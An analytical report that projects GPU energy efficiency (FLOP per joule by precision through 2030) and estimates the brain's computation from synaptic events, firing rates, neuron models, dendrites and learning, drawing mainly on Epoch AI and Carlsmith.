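The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), a long-range forecast by engineers from across the industry, is about size rather than energy. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* quotes the 2022 edition, which projected that "ground rule scaling", the shrinking of the smallest widths and gaps a process allows, would level off around 2028. Manufacturers can still fit in more transistors after that by stacking them, but stacking doesn't by itself reduce the energy each transistor uses to switch, and it makes heat harder to remove.

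### Modelling transistors and cores

Epoch AI's model estimates how far transistors can shrink and how fast GPUs will be at that limit. It is based on data from 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. From 21 candidate features, Epoch AI chose two that together account for 95% of the variation in the logarithm of throughput. One is the number of cores, the small processors that work in parallel on a GPU. The other is process size, the number of nanometres in the name of the manufacturing process. Process size no longer measures any particular part of a transistor, but it has tracked the real dimensions closely.

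With rounded coefficients, the fitted equation is:

log10(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log10(cores) − 0.40 × log10(process size in nm)

Doubling the number of cores therefore multiplies throughput by 1.9, and halving the process size multiplies it by 1.3. The H100 is a fair test of the equation because it came out after the period the data cover. For its 16,896 cores and 4-nanometre process size, the equation gives 5.2 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Nvidia rates the chip at 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s, about 30% higher.

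These are 32-bit floating-point (FP32) operations on the ordinary cores. The model leaves out tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices and perform most AI computation.

Epoch AI extended the historical trends in both features until each reached a limit. It assumed that the limit on process size could be no lower than 0.7 nanometres, not much more than the width of a silicon atom, and would probably be below 3 nanometres. Once transistors stop shrinking, designers can still add cores by using fewer transistors for each. Epoch AI guessed that this would stop working around the lowest ratios seen so far, which were 600,000 transistors per core for any GPU and about 2.4 million for GPUs used in machine learning.

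Epoch AI then ran the projection 1,000 times, drawing different values for the limits and growth rates. In the median run, transistors stop shrinking around 2030 and the number of cores stops growing around 2033. Throughput levels off at between 10^14 and 10^15 FLOP/s. In 2022, Intel forecast that chips would reach the upper end of that range by 2030.

Converting this ceiling to FP16 operations per joule also requires assuming a ratio of FP16 to FP32 performance and a power draw. The H100's tensor cores perform about 15 times as many FP16 operations per second as its ordinary cores do at FP32. If that ratio holds and the chip draws 700 watts, the ceiling is 2 × 10^12 to 2 × 10^13 FP16 FLOP/J. The reference value is at the top of that range. A power draw of 700 watts fits the model better than Rubin's 2,300 watts because Epoch AI assumed that GPUs would stay roughly the same size. Using Rubin's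 figure would make the range about a third as high.

This is weak evidence against the reference value. The model leaves out power, stacked chips and changes in tensor core design. Its ceiling also spans a factor of ten, which is compatible with most of the growth rates in the table above. The model is more useful for timing, since it suggests that transistors could stop shrinking at about the end of the forecast period.

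### Which gains can continue?

Rubin at FP4 performs 11 times as many operations per joule as the H100 does at FP16, partly because of its lower precision. In its newest hardware data, which track computing power per dollar, Epoch AI adjusts for precision by multiplying each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the format, so a 4-bit operation counts for a quarter of a 16-bit one. With the same adjustment applied to energy, Rubin is 2.7 times as efficient as the H100, an improvement of 28% a year, and lower precision accounts for the remaining factor of four.

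Smaller transistors explain only part of the factor of 2.7. The H100 uses a version of TSMC's N5 process, and TSMC advertised up to 30% less power for N3 than for N5, which would increase operations per joule by a factor of at most 1.4. That leaves a factor of at least 1.9 for better circuit design, including Nvidia's choice to use Rubin's extra transistors for low-precision arithmetic.

Before that, the big gain came from tensor cores. An ordinary core needs an instruction for every operation or two and fetches the numbers each time. A tensor core multiplies whole blocks of numbers on one instruction and reuses each number several times, so a larger share of the energy goes into arithmetic. In the H100, moving from FP32 to FP16 on the ordinary cores doubles the throughput, and moving to tensor cores multiplies it by another 7.4. Nvidia introduced tensor cores with the V100 in 2017 and can't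 repeat the gain from switching to them. Designers can still refine the circuits, but as arithmetic takes up more of the total energy, they can save less by cutting overhead.

The room to lower precision is also running out. Precision can be halved only twice more below FP4, and a 2-bit number can take just four values. EPRI doubted that even the step from 16 to 8 bits would deliver its full theoretical doubling in training, because models might learn less well or use the hardware less fully. Lowering precision also cannot raise a projection for FP16, where the precision is fixed by definition.

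The reference value of 2 × 10^13 FLOP/J would be hard to reach in FP16 even with excellent circuits. Neural networks mostly perform multiply-accumulates, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Each counts as two FLOPs, so the reference value allows 0.1 picojoules per multiply-accumulate. Mamaluy and colleagues estimate that the logic alone uses 0.1 to 5 picojoules in digital designs, with the most efficient 8-bit designs at the bottom of the range. An FP16 chip would also have to power its memory and wiring within the same 0.1 picojoules. The estimated range may be somewhat too high for the newest processes, since Rubin already uses only 0.13 picojoules per multiply-accumulate for the whole chip at FP4, but a 16-bit multiplication needs far more switching than a 4-bit one.

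Operators can also save energy without better chips, but only up to a limit. EPRI estimates that the rest of the server and cluster roughly doubles the power used per GPU, from 700 watts to about 1,500 for an H100, so eliminating all of this overhead would gain a factor of two. Large training runs typically reach 30 to 40% of peak throughput, so running at the peak would gain a factor of about 2.5. EPRI found no clear trend in either overhead or utilization. Improving them would raise a data centre's sustained efficiency but not the chip's peak FLOP/J.

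The table below projects operations per joule at three rates of improvement, starting from the best 2026 figures for Nvidia's chips, which are Blackwell's for FP16 and Rubin's for FP8 and FP4. The lowest rate includes only the energy savings TSMC has promised. The middle rate continues the pace from the H100 to Rubin, adjusted for precision, and the highest is Epoch AI's trend.

| Precision | FLOP/J in 2026 | 2030 at 19% a year | 2030 at 28% a year | 2030 at 40% a year |
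|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 2.3 × 10^12 | 4.5 × 10^12 | 6.0 × 10^12 | 8.6 × 10^12 |
| FP8 | 7.6 × 10^12 | 1.5 × 10^13 | 2.0 × 10^13 | 2.9 × 10^13 |
| FP4 | 1.5 × 10^13 | 3.0 × 10^13 | 4.1 × 10^13 | 5.8 × 10^13 |

The middle column seems most likely for FP8 and FP4. Reaching it would require a gain of about a third beyond TSMC's savings, which is less than Nvidia's designers achieved between the H100 and Rubin. For FP16, even the middle column may be optimistic, because Nvidia has let FP16 efficiency fall since 2024 and has little commercial reason to restore it. A chip that reaches 2 × 10^13 operations per joule in 2030 will most likely use 8-bit numbers to do it, and the generation after Rubin may reach that figure sooner with 4-bit numbers.

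## How many operations per second does the brain perform if its synaptic events are counted?

Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second comes from the commonest method of estimating the brain's computation, which is to count synaptic events and decide how many FLOPs each one is worth:

C = synapses × spikes per second × FLOPs per synaptic event

In a 2020 report, Joe Carlsmith estimates that the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, that each receives an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, and that each spike arriving at a synapse requires 1 to 100 FLOPs. Multiplying the low values gives 10^13 FLOPs per second, and multiplying the high values gives 10^17.

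The true figure is unlikely to be near either end, because all three inputs would have to be extreme in the same direction. If the inputs are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, C has a median of 10^15 and a 90% chance of being between 7 × 10^13 and 1.4 × 10^16. These figures assume that Carlsmith's ranges are right, and the evidence for those ranges varies a good deal.

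### Synapse counts

Most of the estimates Carlsmith found give 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, or 10^14 to 10^15 in total for the brain's about 100 billion neurons. Synapses are hard to count because they start to decay soon after death and are 200 to 500 nanometres across, so researchers need an electron microscope to see them.

The best synapse counts are for the neocortex, which makes up most of the human cortex. Tang and colleagues found an average of 1.64 × 10^14 neocortical synapses in five young men, according to *Neuron firing rates in humans*, by AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) uses a density of 700 million synapses per cubic millimetre, which gives 3.3 × 10^14 for the neocortex's 475 cubic centimetres. Both figures are above 10^14, so 10^14 is too low for the whole brain.

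Some of the higher totals probably come from applying the neocortex's average number of synapses per neuron to the whole brain. AI Impacts suspects that a Wikipedia article did this when it assigned 7,000 synapses to each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. The paper that the article cited gives that figure for the 20 billion neurons of the neocortex. About 80% of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are small cells with comparatively few synapses. Sandberg's figure of 8,000 synapses per neuron may be too high for the same reason.

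Age may also matter. The same Wikipedia article estimated about 10^15 synapses for a three-year-old and 1 to 5 × 10^14 for an adult. The adult range fits the neocortex counts better than 10^15 does.

### Firing rates

Nobody can record from every neuron at once, so Lennie worked out the average firing rate in the human cortex from its energy supply. When a neuron fires, sodium flows into cells and potassium flows out, and pumps in the cell membranes use ATP to push them back. Dividing the energy available for this work by the energy needed for one spike gives the number of spikes the cortex can sustain.

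Brain scans show that the cortex uses about 0.4 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute. Each molecule of glucose yields about 30 molecules of ATP, so 475 grams of cortex produces 3.4 × 10^21 molecules of ATP per minute. Ion pumps use half of this, or 1.7 × 10^21. Lennie estimated that the pumps use 1.3 × 10^21 of these molecules to keep cells at their resting voltage, whether or not the cells fire. That leaves 3.9 × 10^20 for spikes.

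For the cost of a spike, Lennie started from an analysis of rat neurons by Attwell and Laughlin and scaled it up, because human neurons have longer branches and more synapses. He arrived at 2.4 × 10^9 molecules of ATP. About half pays for the currents that the spike sets off in receiving neurons, and most of the rest for carrying the spike along the neuron's own branches. The pumps account for 2.2 × 10^9 of the total. With 19 billion neurons in the cortex and 60 seconds in a minute, the average rate is

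3.9 × 10^20 ÷ (60 × 1.9 × 10^10 × 2.2 × 10^9) = 0.16 spikes per second

or about one spike every six seconds.

This result is sensitive to error because the energy left for spikes is a small difference between two large numbers. If maintaining the resting voltage took 10% less energy, the energy left for spikes would rise by a third. Lennie therefore repeated the calculation with several inputs, each changed to allow more spikes, and got 0.94 spikes per second. By his best estimate, an average of 1.8 spikes per second in the cortex would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and an average of 13 would take more than the whole body uses.

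Attwell and Laughlin probably overestimated the energy a spike uses. They based their figure for carrying the spike on the squid giant axon, but according to *Synapses*, vertebrate axons let in less excess sodium. Even if carrying the spike took no energy, Lennie's calculation would give only 0.27 spikes per second.

Rodent neurons fire more often; *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* (2017) cites averages of 1.5 to 4 spikes per second. Human neurons probably don't have enough energy to fire that often. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, found that glucose use per neuron varied by only 40% across six species of rodents and primates, including humans, but Lennie estimates that a spike uses 3.3 times as much energy in human cortex as in rat cortex.

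Recordings from living brains often give higher rates, partly because researchers find neurons by detecting their spikes and so miss the ones that rarely fire. Shoham and colleagues estimated that at least 90% of neurons may fire too rarely to be detected. In a study of the visual cortex that AI Impacts cites, neurons averaged about 4 spikes per second in anaesthetised cats and 14 to 18 in awake macaques, but the experimenters used only cells that responded to visual stimuli. Dividing by ten to allow for the silent cells gives 0.4 to 1.8 spikes per second.

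AI Impacts estimated that neurons across the whole brain fire an average of 0.1 to 2 times per second. It based this partly on Lennie's figure for the cortex, which it scaled up by assuming that energy use rises in proportion to firing rate. That assumption is weak because Lennie attributes only 13% of the cortex's energy use to spikes. Carlsmith gave most weight to the energy evidence and chose 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. The experts he consulted tended to use 1 to 10, and a rate of 10 would raise the top of his range for the brain's computation to 10^18 FLOP/s.

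Many older estimates use 10 to 200 spikes per second per neuron. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used 200 in 1999. In a later version of his estimate, he assumed that a neuron takes five milliseconds to reset, which limits it to 200 spikes per second, so he had apparently used a neuron's maximum rate as its average. Neurons in monkeys reach 100 spikes per second for short periods during a task, but if every neuron in the human cortex sustained that rate, the cortex would need 79 times its normal energy.

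A neuron with more synapses uses more energy per spike, so the same energy supply supports fewer spikes. In Lennie's calculation, doubling the number of synapses per neuron would increase the number of synaptic events by only about a quarter. His figures imply 5 × 10^13 events per second in the cortex, or 3 × 10^14 at the higher firing rate of 0.94 spikes per second. Carlsmith's upper figure of 10^15 events per second for the whole brain combines the highest synapse count with the highest firing rate, so it is probably too high.

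### The cost of a synaptic event

The simplest model of a synaptic event is a single addition of the synapse's weight, as in IBM's TrueNorth chip. Artificial neural networks usually perform a multiply-accumulate (two FLOPs) for each weight. But each input in such a network is more like a firing rate than a single spike, and a neuron needs several spikes to convey a rate, so the comparison suggests fewer than two FLOPs per spike.

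Real synapses are also unreliable. The chance that an arriving spike releases a chemical signal ranges from under 10% at some synapses to over 90% at others. Lennie assumed that half of all arriving spikes fail to release one. A model could copy this by drawing a random number for each event, which Christiano thought would take little computation. Most neural network models leave the randomness out. But the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that it is an open question whether the brain manipulates the randomness in more complex ways.

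Counting each synaptic event as a single addition also ignores timing. The ion channels at a synapse open and close gradually, so the current rises and fades over several milliseconds, and two spikes add up fully only if they arrive close together. In 2010, Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer who designs brain-inspired circuits, treated the synapse as a filter that turns each spike into a response lasting 20 milliseconds. He budgeted two FLOPs per millisecond for this, or 40 per event. Operations for multiplying by the synapse's weight and for learning brought his total to about 50 FLOPs per event. For 240 trillion synapses and 5 spikes per second, that comes to 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which he regarded as a lower bound.

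A program may be able to avoid most of these operations. If all the synapses on a neuron have the same time course, it can add up their weights first and apply the filter once to the total. The number of filtering operations then depends on the number of neurons, which is thousands of times smaller than the number of synapses. Two of Carlsmith's experts thought that a model could summarise the time course fairly easily or leave it out. He still chose 100 FLOPs as his upper figure, to cover Sarpeshkar's 40 and anything else the simple model misses.

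Counting events also assumes that a synapse performs no operations while it is silent. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. At one step per millisecond, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times the number of synaptic events. Carlsmith acknowledges that his estimate depends heavily on his choice to count events. There is a precedent for this choice in the large simulation of the cortex that Ananthanarayanan and colleagues built in 2009, which updated neurons at every step but synapses only when a spike arrived. This approach is good enough only if nothing important happens at a synapse between spikes, and learning is the process most likely to be missed.

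### Bits per synapse

A chip's efficiency depends on its precision, so comparing it with the brain depends partly on how finely the brain can set a synapse's weight. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) estimated this from the sizes of synapses in the rat hippocampus, a region important for memory. Larger synapses are generally stronger, so size can stand in for weight.

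In a three-dimensional reconstruction from electron microscope images, Bartol and colleagues found axons that made two or more synapses on the same dendrite. These synapses share a history, because the same spikes have reached them and the same neuron has responded. If that history determined a synapse's size exactly, the synapses in each pair would be the same size, so any difference between them shows how imprecisely the brain sets the size.

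Comparing these differences with the full range of sizes gave at least 4.7 bits per synapse, or about 26 distinguishable strengths. "Distinguishable" is a fairly loose standard, meaning that an ideal observer could tell whether a synapse was above or below a given strength 69% of the time.

Most other estimates of the number of bits per synapse are lower. A 2008 review by Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom cited figures from 0.25 to 5 bits. Lahiri and Ganguli wrote in 2013 that some synapses may have as few as two distinguishable strengths, which is one bit. In 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador estimated "a few" bits. Olin-Ammentorp still used 4.7 bits in 2025.

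The receiving neuron's voltage may need slightly more precision than the weights. The neuroscientist Christof Koch put the voltage's precision at 6 to 7 bits. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit operations would be enough for the whole calculation. If so, a chip's FP8 rating is a better match for a count of synaptic events than its FP16 rating.

### Other counts by the same method

People have been making this calculation since at least the 1980s. The table below lists the inputs used by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, the chip designer Carver Mead, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, Bostrom, Kurzweil and the physicist Max Tegmark, followed by two recent sets of inputs. The last column shows the result of combining each author's synapse count with one spike per second and one operation per event.

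| Source | Synapses | Spikes per second | Operations per event | Published result, per second | At one spike per second and one operation per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 10^15 | 10 | 1 | 10^16 | 10^15 |
| Mead, 1990 | 10^16 | 10 | 1 | 10^16 | 10^16 |
| Freitas, 1996 | 10^13 | 10 | 1/64 | 10^12 | 10^13 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 | 10^17 | 5 × 10^14 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^14 | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10^16 | 10^14 |
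| Tegmark, 2017 | 10^15 | 1 | 1 | 10^15 | 10^15 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 0.1 to 1 | 1 to 100 | 10^13 to 10^17 | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Olin-Ammentorp, 2025 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 0.7 | 1 | 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14 | 10^14 to 10^15 |

Some of the published results don't follow exactly from their inputs. Carlsmith noticed that Mead's inputs give 10^17 rather than 10^16, so one of Mead's numbers must be wrong. Bostrom counted five bits in each signal, treated each bit as an operation, and rounded 2.5 × 10^17 down. Freitas counted each event as one bit and divided by 64 because supercomputers of the time worked on 64-bit numbers.

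As published, the six older estimates span a factor of 100,000. If they all used the same firing rate and the same number of operations per synaptic event, all but Mead's and Freitas's would fall between 10^14 and 10^15 operations per second. Mead's synapse count is ten times the highest in Carlsmith's range, and Freitas assumed only 10 billion neurons. The estimates therefore differ mainly in quantities that neuroscientists could in principle measure.

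Their agreement on the method is weak evidence for it, because they all assumed that a synaptic event is the right thing to count. As a partly independent check, Merkle estimated the number of synaptic events from the energy needed to carry a spike a given distance and the number of synapses along the way. He got 2 × 10^15 per second, a fifth of his direct count.

Estimates that count something other than synaptic events vary far more. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reports a range of 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s across the literature. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* (2026), for example, cites 10^3 operations per second per neuron for ordinary electrical signalling, or about 9 × 10^13 for the whole brain. It also cites 10^13 per neuron under a speculative theory that protein fibres compute by quantum effects.

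### Is a synaptic event the right unit?

Olin-Ammentorp uses the method but calls it "undoubtedly reductive" to compare a synapse's timed and partly random release of chemicals with the multiplication of two numbers. The justification is that modern AI systems are built on the same simplification. This is a reasonable basis for comparing a chip with the brain, but it doesn't show that the simplification keeps everything the brain needs to perform its tasks.

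The method could also give far too high a figure. Carlsmith illustrates this by applying it to a V100 chip as if he didn't know how the chip worked. The V100 has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles per second. Counting one FLOP per transistor per cycle gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the chip's actual rating. If synapses are more like transistors than like arithmetic units, counting their events could similarly overstate the brain's computation.

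Some evidence suggests that individual neurons are too fine a unit. Neurons are noisy, and the brain seems to use many of them to represent one quantity. Wärnberg and Kumar report that about ten variables can describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. A model that tracked those variables directly might need far less than 10^13 FLOP/s. Carlsmith wrote that this would be at the top of his list if he had more time, but he did not estimate how much lower the figure might be.

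### How much is probably enough?

Taking all his methods together, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that a computer with the right software could match the human brain using 10^15 FLOP/s. He estimates a less than 10% chance that it would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

He also gives probabilities for the narrower question of how many FLOP/s it would take to run a model that performs the brain's tasks with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse. Each unit or connection must play roughly the same role as the neuron or synapse it represents.

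| FLOP/s needed for such a model | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| Below 10^13 | 15% |
| 10^13 to 10^15 | 30% |
| 10^15 to 10^17 | 30% |
| 10^17 to 10^21 | 20% |
| Above 10^21 | 5% |

These figures give 10^15 a 45% chance of being enough. That is consistent with his broader conclusion, because a machine that can do the tasks in any way may need less computation than one that has to copy the brain's structure.

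Carlsmith asks readers to treat all of these numbers as tentative. Neuroscientists have reached no consensus on the question. The experts he interviewed were not a representative sample, and he thinks his way of finding them may have favoured people sympathetic to lower estimates. Even basic claims about the brain can turn out to be wrong. Textbooks long stated that glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, outnumber neurons ten to one, until better counts put the ratio at about one to one.

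His upper and lower figures are also less independent than they look. He began with one FLOP per synaptic event and then checked how many complications an extra factor of 10 to 100 would cover. He made separate estimates for learning and for the processes that determine when a neuron fires, but the ranges were almost the same, partly because he had started from the same baseline.

Evidence on energy use and synapse counts suggests roughly 10^14 synaptic events per second, so 10^15 FLOP/s would allow about ten FLOPs per event. That is more than enough if each event is a single addition, but only a quarter of what Sarpeshkar allowed for the synapse's response over time. The ten FLOPs must also cover learning and any processing of inputs in a neuron's dendrites before the neuron fires.

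## How much larger is the estimate if neurons must be modelled in more detail?

Counting synaptic events leaves out the computation that determines when each neuron fires. With fairly simple neuron models, that computation takes between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s, the same range that Carlsmith gives for the synapses. Modelling what happens in neurons' dendrites might take 10^21 FLOP/s, and simulating the brain molecule by molecule would take about 10^43.

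### The cost of deciding when to fire

A neuron's voltage changes all the time, and a simulation normally recalculates it every millisecond or more often, whether or not the neuron is about to fire. With 10^11 neurons and 1,000 updates a second for each, that is 10^14 updates per second. There are about as many synaptic events per second, even though synapses outnumber neurons by a factor of thousands, because each synapse has an event only about once a second or less.

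The total therefore depends on how many FLOPs each update takes. In an integrate-and-fire model, incoming spikes push a single voltage up or down, and the neuron fires and resets when the voltage reaches a threshold. The Hodgkin-Huxley model is closer to the biology, treating the membrane as an electrical circuit in which each type of ion channel is a resistance that varies with the voltage. Simulating it requires solving several equations every tenth of a millisecond. In 2003, the computational neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich reduced models of this kind to two equations. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) common in artificial neural networks takes the fewest FLOPs, since it passes on its input if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero.

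Except in the ReLU row, the FLOP counts below come from a 2004 comparison by Izhikevich, which Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce in their 2008 roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute. The ReLU row uses Carlsmith's assumption of one FLOP every 10 milliseconds. The last column shows how many features of real neurons' firing each model can reproduce, such as firing in bursts or slowing down under a steady input.

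| Neuron model | FLOPs per simulated millisecond | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons | Firing features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 100 | 10^13 | – |
| Integrate-and-fire, simplest version | 5 | 5,000 | 5 × 10^14 | 3 |
| Integrate-and-fire-or-burst | 13 | 13,000 | 1.3 × 10^15 | 10 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 13,000 | 1.3 × 10^15 | 21 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1,200 | 1.2 × 10^6 | 1.2 × 10^17 | 19 |

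Izhikevich's model does at least as well as Hodgkin-Huxley with about a hundredth of the computation. He scored his own model, though, and may have marked other models as lacking a feature only because he could not find the right settings in a reasonable time.

A program might not have to update every neuron at every step. Sarpeshkar assigns 1,200 FLOPs to a firing decision but apparently counts them only when the neuron spikes. At one spike per second per neuron, that comes to 1.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole brain, a thousandth of the Hodgkin-Huxley figure. Christiano similarly suggested adding up a neuron's inputs over a longer period and then calculating all its spikes for that period at once.

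Updating a neuron whenever a spike reaches it is a more cautious scheme, but it may not reduce the amount of computation. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that a neuron with 10,000 synapses, each receiving one spike a second, gets an input every 0.1 milliseconds on average, which is as often as a Hodgkin-Huxley simulation updates. A neuron with 1,000 synapses, each receiving 0.1 spikes a second, would need only 100 updates a second.

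Hansel and colleagues found that large simulated networks of integrate-and-fire neurons synchronise incorrectly unless the time steps are very short. Steps of a thousandth of a millisecond would raise the integrate-and-fire total to about 10^18 FLOP/s. But the neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith builds networks of such neurons that recognise handwritten digits, and he typically uses steps of one millisecond. Very short steps may matter more for reproducing a network's exact behaviour than for making it useful.

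### Which neuron model is good enough?

Researchers usually test a neuron model by injecting a fluctuating current into a living neuron in a dish and checking whether the model, given the same current, fires at the same moments. Neurons don't respond identically each time, so researchers count only the predictable spikes. In a review by Naud and Gerstner, simple models predicted 60 to 82% of these for pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, and 60 to 100% for a type of fast-firing inhibitory neuron. In a living animal, a threshold model predicted 90.5% of the spiking of a neuron that relays signals from the eye to the cortex.

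These percentages are hard to interpret. Injecting current into the cell body bypasses the dendrites, so the test leaves out whatever they do. Neuroscientists also disagree about whether the exact timing of spikes matters or only their rate. In most parts of the brain, they don't know what function a neuron performs, so they can't check whether a model performs it. Carlsmith compares the problem to predicting a conversation from statistics about volume, common sounds and turn-taking, which a model could do quite well without ever producing a meaningful sentence.

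Small circuits with a known job are more informative. In crabs and their relatives, about 30 neurons produce the rhythms that drive the stomach muscles, and Hodgkin-Huxley-type models reproduce those rhythms. Prinz and colleagues simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-neuron model of part of the circuit and found that very different settings gave similar rhythms, so a model doesn't need to copy one animal's settings exactly. One neuron in locusts helps them jump away from approaching objects. Its dendrites and cell body seem to carry out a logarithm, a multiplication and an addition, which a program could perform without simulating the neuron.

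These cases may be easier than most. Eve Marder, who studies the crab circuit, told Carlsmith that most models fail to reproduce its smooth transitions between modes of operation. Stephen Larson of OpenWorm, a project to simulate a tiny nematode worm, said in 2020 that no model yet captured even half of the biological behaviour of the worm's nervous system. A shortage of computing power does not seem to be the main obstacle there.

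Carlsmith's best guess is that a Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron is more than the brain's tasks require, so he uses its 10^17 FLOP/s as his upper figure. He takes Izhikevich's model, at 10^15 FLOP/s, as a reasonable default. His impression is that many, perhaps most, computational neuroscientists with a view on the matter would also call Hodgkin-Huxley overkill.

### What dendrites add

All the models in the table treat a neuron as a single point with one voltage. A real neuron receives its inputs on branches called dendrites, and an input's effect can depend on what else is arriving on the same branch. Dendrites can also produce their own spikes. Moore and colleagues recorded from living animals and found that dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as cell bodies. Since spikes use scarce energy, these dendritic spikes presumably do something useful.

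Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued that the shape of a dendrite limits how much computation it can add. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs. A point model adds them up, at one FLOP each, and applies a nonlinear function, such as a threshold, to the sum for another 10 FLOPs, making 1,010 in total. If the inputs are instead divided among 10 branches, each branch adds up its own 100 inputs and applies its own nonlinear function, and the cell body combines the 10 results in the same way. That takes 1,120 FLOPs, only 11% more. Because the branches form a tree, there can't be more branch points than inputs, and even 1,000 nonlinear functions would require only about 12 times as many FLOPs as the point model.

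The weakness of this argument is that the point model processes all 1,000 inputs at every step. If only synaptic events are counted, at one spike per second per synapse, this neuron needs just one FLOP per millisecond. If the program has to evaluate 10 branches every millisecond, that takes 110 FLOPs, so the dendrites account for nearly all the computation. For 10^11 neurons, 10 branches each would take 10^16 FLOP/s and 100 branches would take 10^17. Both figures are still within Carlsmith's range, and the program might be able to skip inactive branches.

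Modelling a few branches per neuron may be enough. Poirazi and colleagues compared a two-layer network, whose first layer represents the branches, with a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron. The network accounted for 94% of the variation in the simulated neuron's response, compared with 82% for a single layer. Several of Carlsmith's experts also expected a few subunits per neuron to be enough, and one recalled an estimate of around five.

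### A deep network for a single neuron

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, reached a much less reassuring result. They used a detailed simulation of a large pyramidal neuron from the rat's cortex, which divides the cell into many compartments, each with its own voltage and ion channels. They fed the simulation random patterns of incoming spikes and trained artificial neural networks to predict its response, millisecond by millisecond, from the same inputs. They took the size of the smallest network that worked as a measure of the neuron's complexity.

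As a check, the researchers first tried the method on an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses, and a network with a single hidden unit was enough to model it. For the detailed neuron, they tried many networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, but none fit well. They got a good fit only with a temporal convolutional network, which applies the same learned filters at each moment to a window of recent activity. It had seven layers with 128 channels each.

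This network accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the voltage at the cell body. Given one millisecond in which the neuron fired and another in which it didn't, the network gave the first a higher probability of a spike 99.1% of the time. A network with this score could still predict many false spikes, because the neuron is silent in almost every millisecond. A false alarm rate of 0.2% would add two false spikes a second, more than most neurons' real firing rate.

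Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, a type of channel found at many excitatory synapses. The current through them depends on the voltage at that point on the dendrite, so one synapse's effect depends on how active its neighbours are. The current also lasts for tens of milliseconds, so earlier inputs interact with later ones. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units could reproduce the neuron. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives the required depth as five to eight layers and reports that the network also worked on inputs very unlike its training data.

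Carlsmith worked out the cost, and the lead author told him it looked about right. The first layer applies 128 filters to 35 milliseconds of input from 1,278 synapses, and the other six each apply 128 filters to 35 milliseconds of output from the 128 channels below:

1,278 × 35 × 128 + 6 × (128 × 35 × 128) = 9.2 million multiply-accumulates per millisecond

Modelling neurons in this detail would take about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron and 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. The total is 20,000 times Carlsmith's upper figure for firing decisions.

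This is probably far more than the brain's tasks require. Training finds a network that works, but not necessarily the one that needs the fewest operations. Beniaguev and colleagues call their measure an upper bound and say a much smaller network may exist. The first layer does more than half of the multiplications, but at one spike per second only about 45 of the 44,730 values in its window would be nonzero, so skipping the zeros would cut the total by about 60%.

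The network is itself a simplified version of a more detailed simulation, and it ran about 2,000 times as fast. From this speedup, Carlsmith very loosely estimates that running the full simulation for every neuron would take 10^24 FLOP/s. Since one round of training removed a factor of about a thousand with little loss of accuracy, the computation could probably be reduced further. The network also had to predict the voltage as well as the spikes, although other neurons mostly respond to the spikes.

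The figure may still be too low. The detailed simulation is itself a simplification, and nobody has checked it against a living neuron receiving natural input at all its synapses, because experimenters cannot reliably measure or control those inputs. Deep-network models of neurons in the retina also require a lot of computation.

A system can also be hard to predict without being able to compute a lot, as with a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to forecast but can't be used as a computer. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing a neuron's computing ability more directly, by teaching a single pyramidal neuron to do something a seven-layer network can do, such as classifying handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the high figure, but Christiano was very sceptical that the test would succeed.

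### Learning

A brain model with fixed synapses couldn't form lasting memories. Sandberg and Bostrom expect it would resemble a severely confused person with amnesia. The amount of computation that learning adds depends on which learning rule the brain uses, and neuroscientists have not agreed on one.

The classic proposals for how the brain learns are Hebbian rules, which strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity of the two neurons it joins. They take perhaps three to five FLOPs per update. Gradient descent, the method that trains most AI systems, calculates each weight's contribution to an error by passing backwards through the network. The backward pass takes about as many FLOPs as the forward one, so learning this way doubles the total. Three of the experts Carlsmith consulted favoured estimates close to this.

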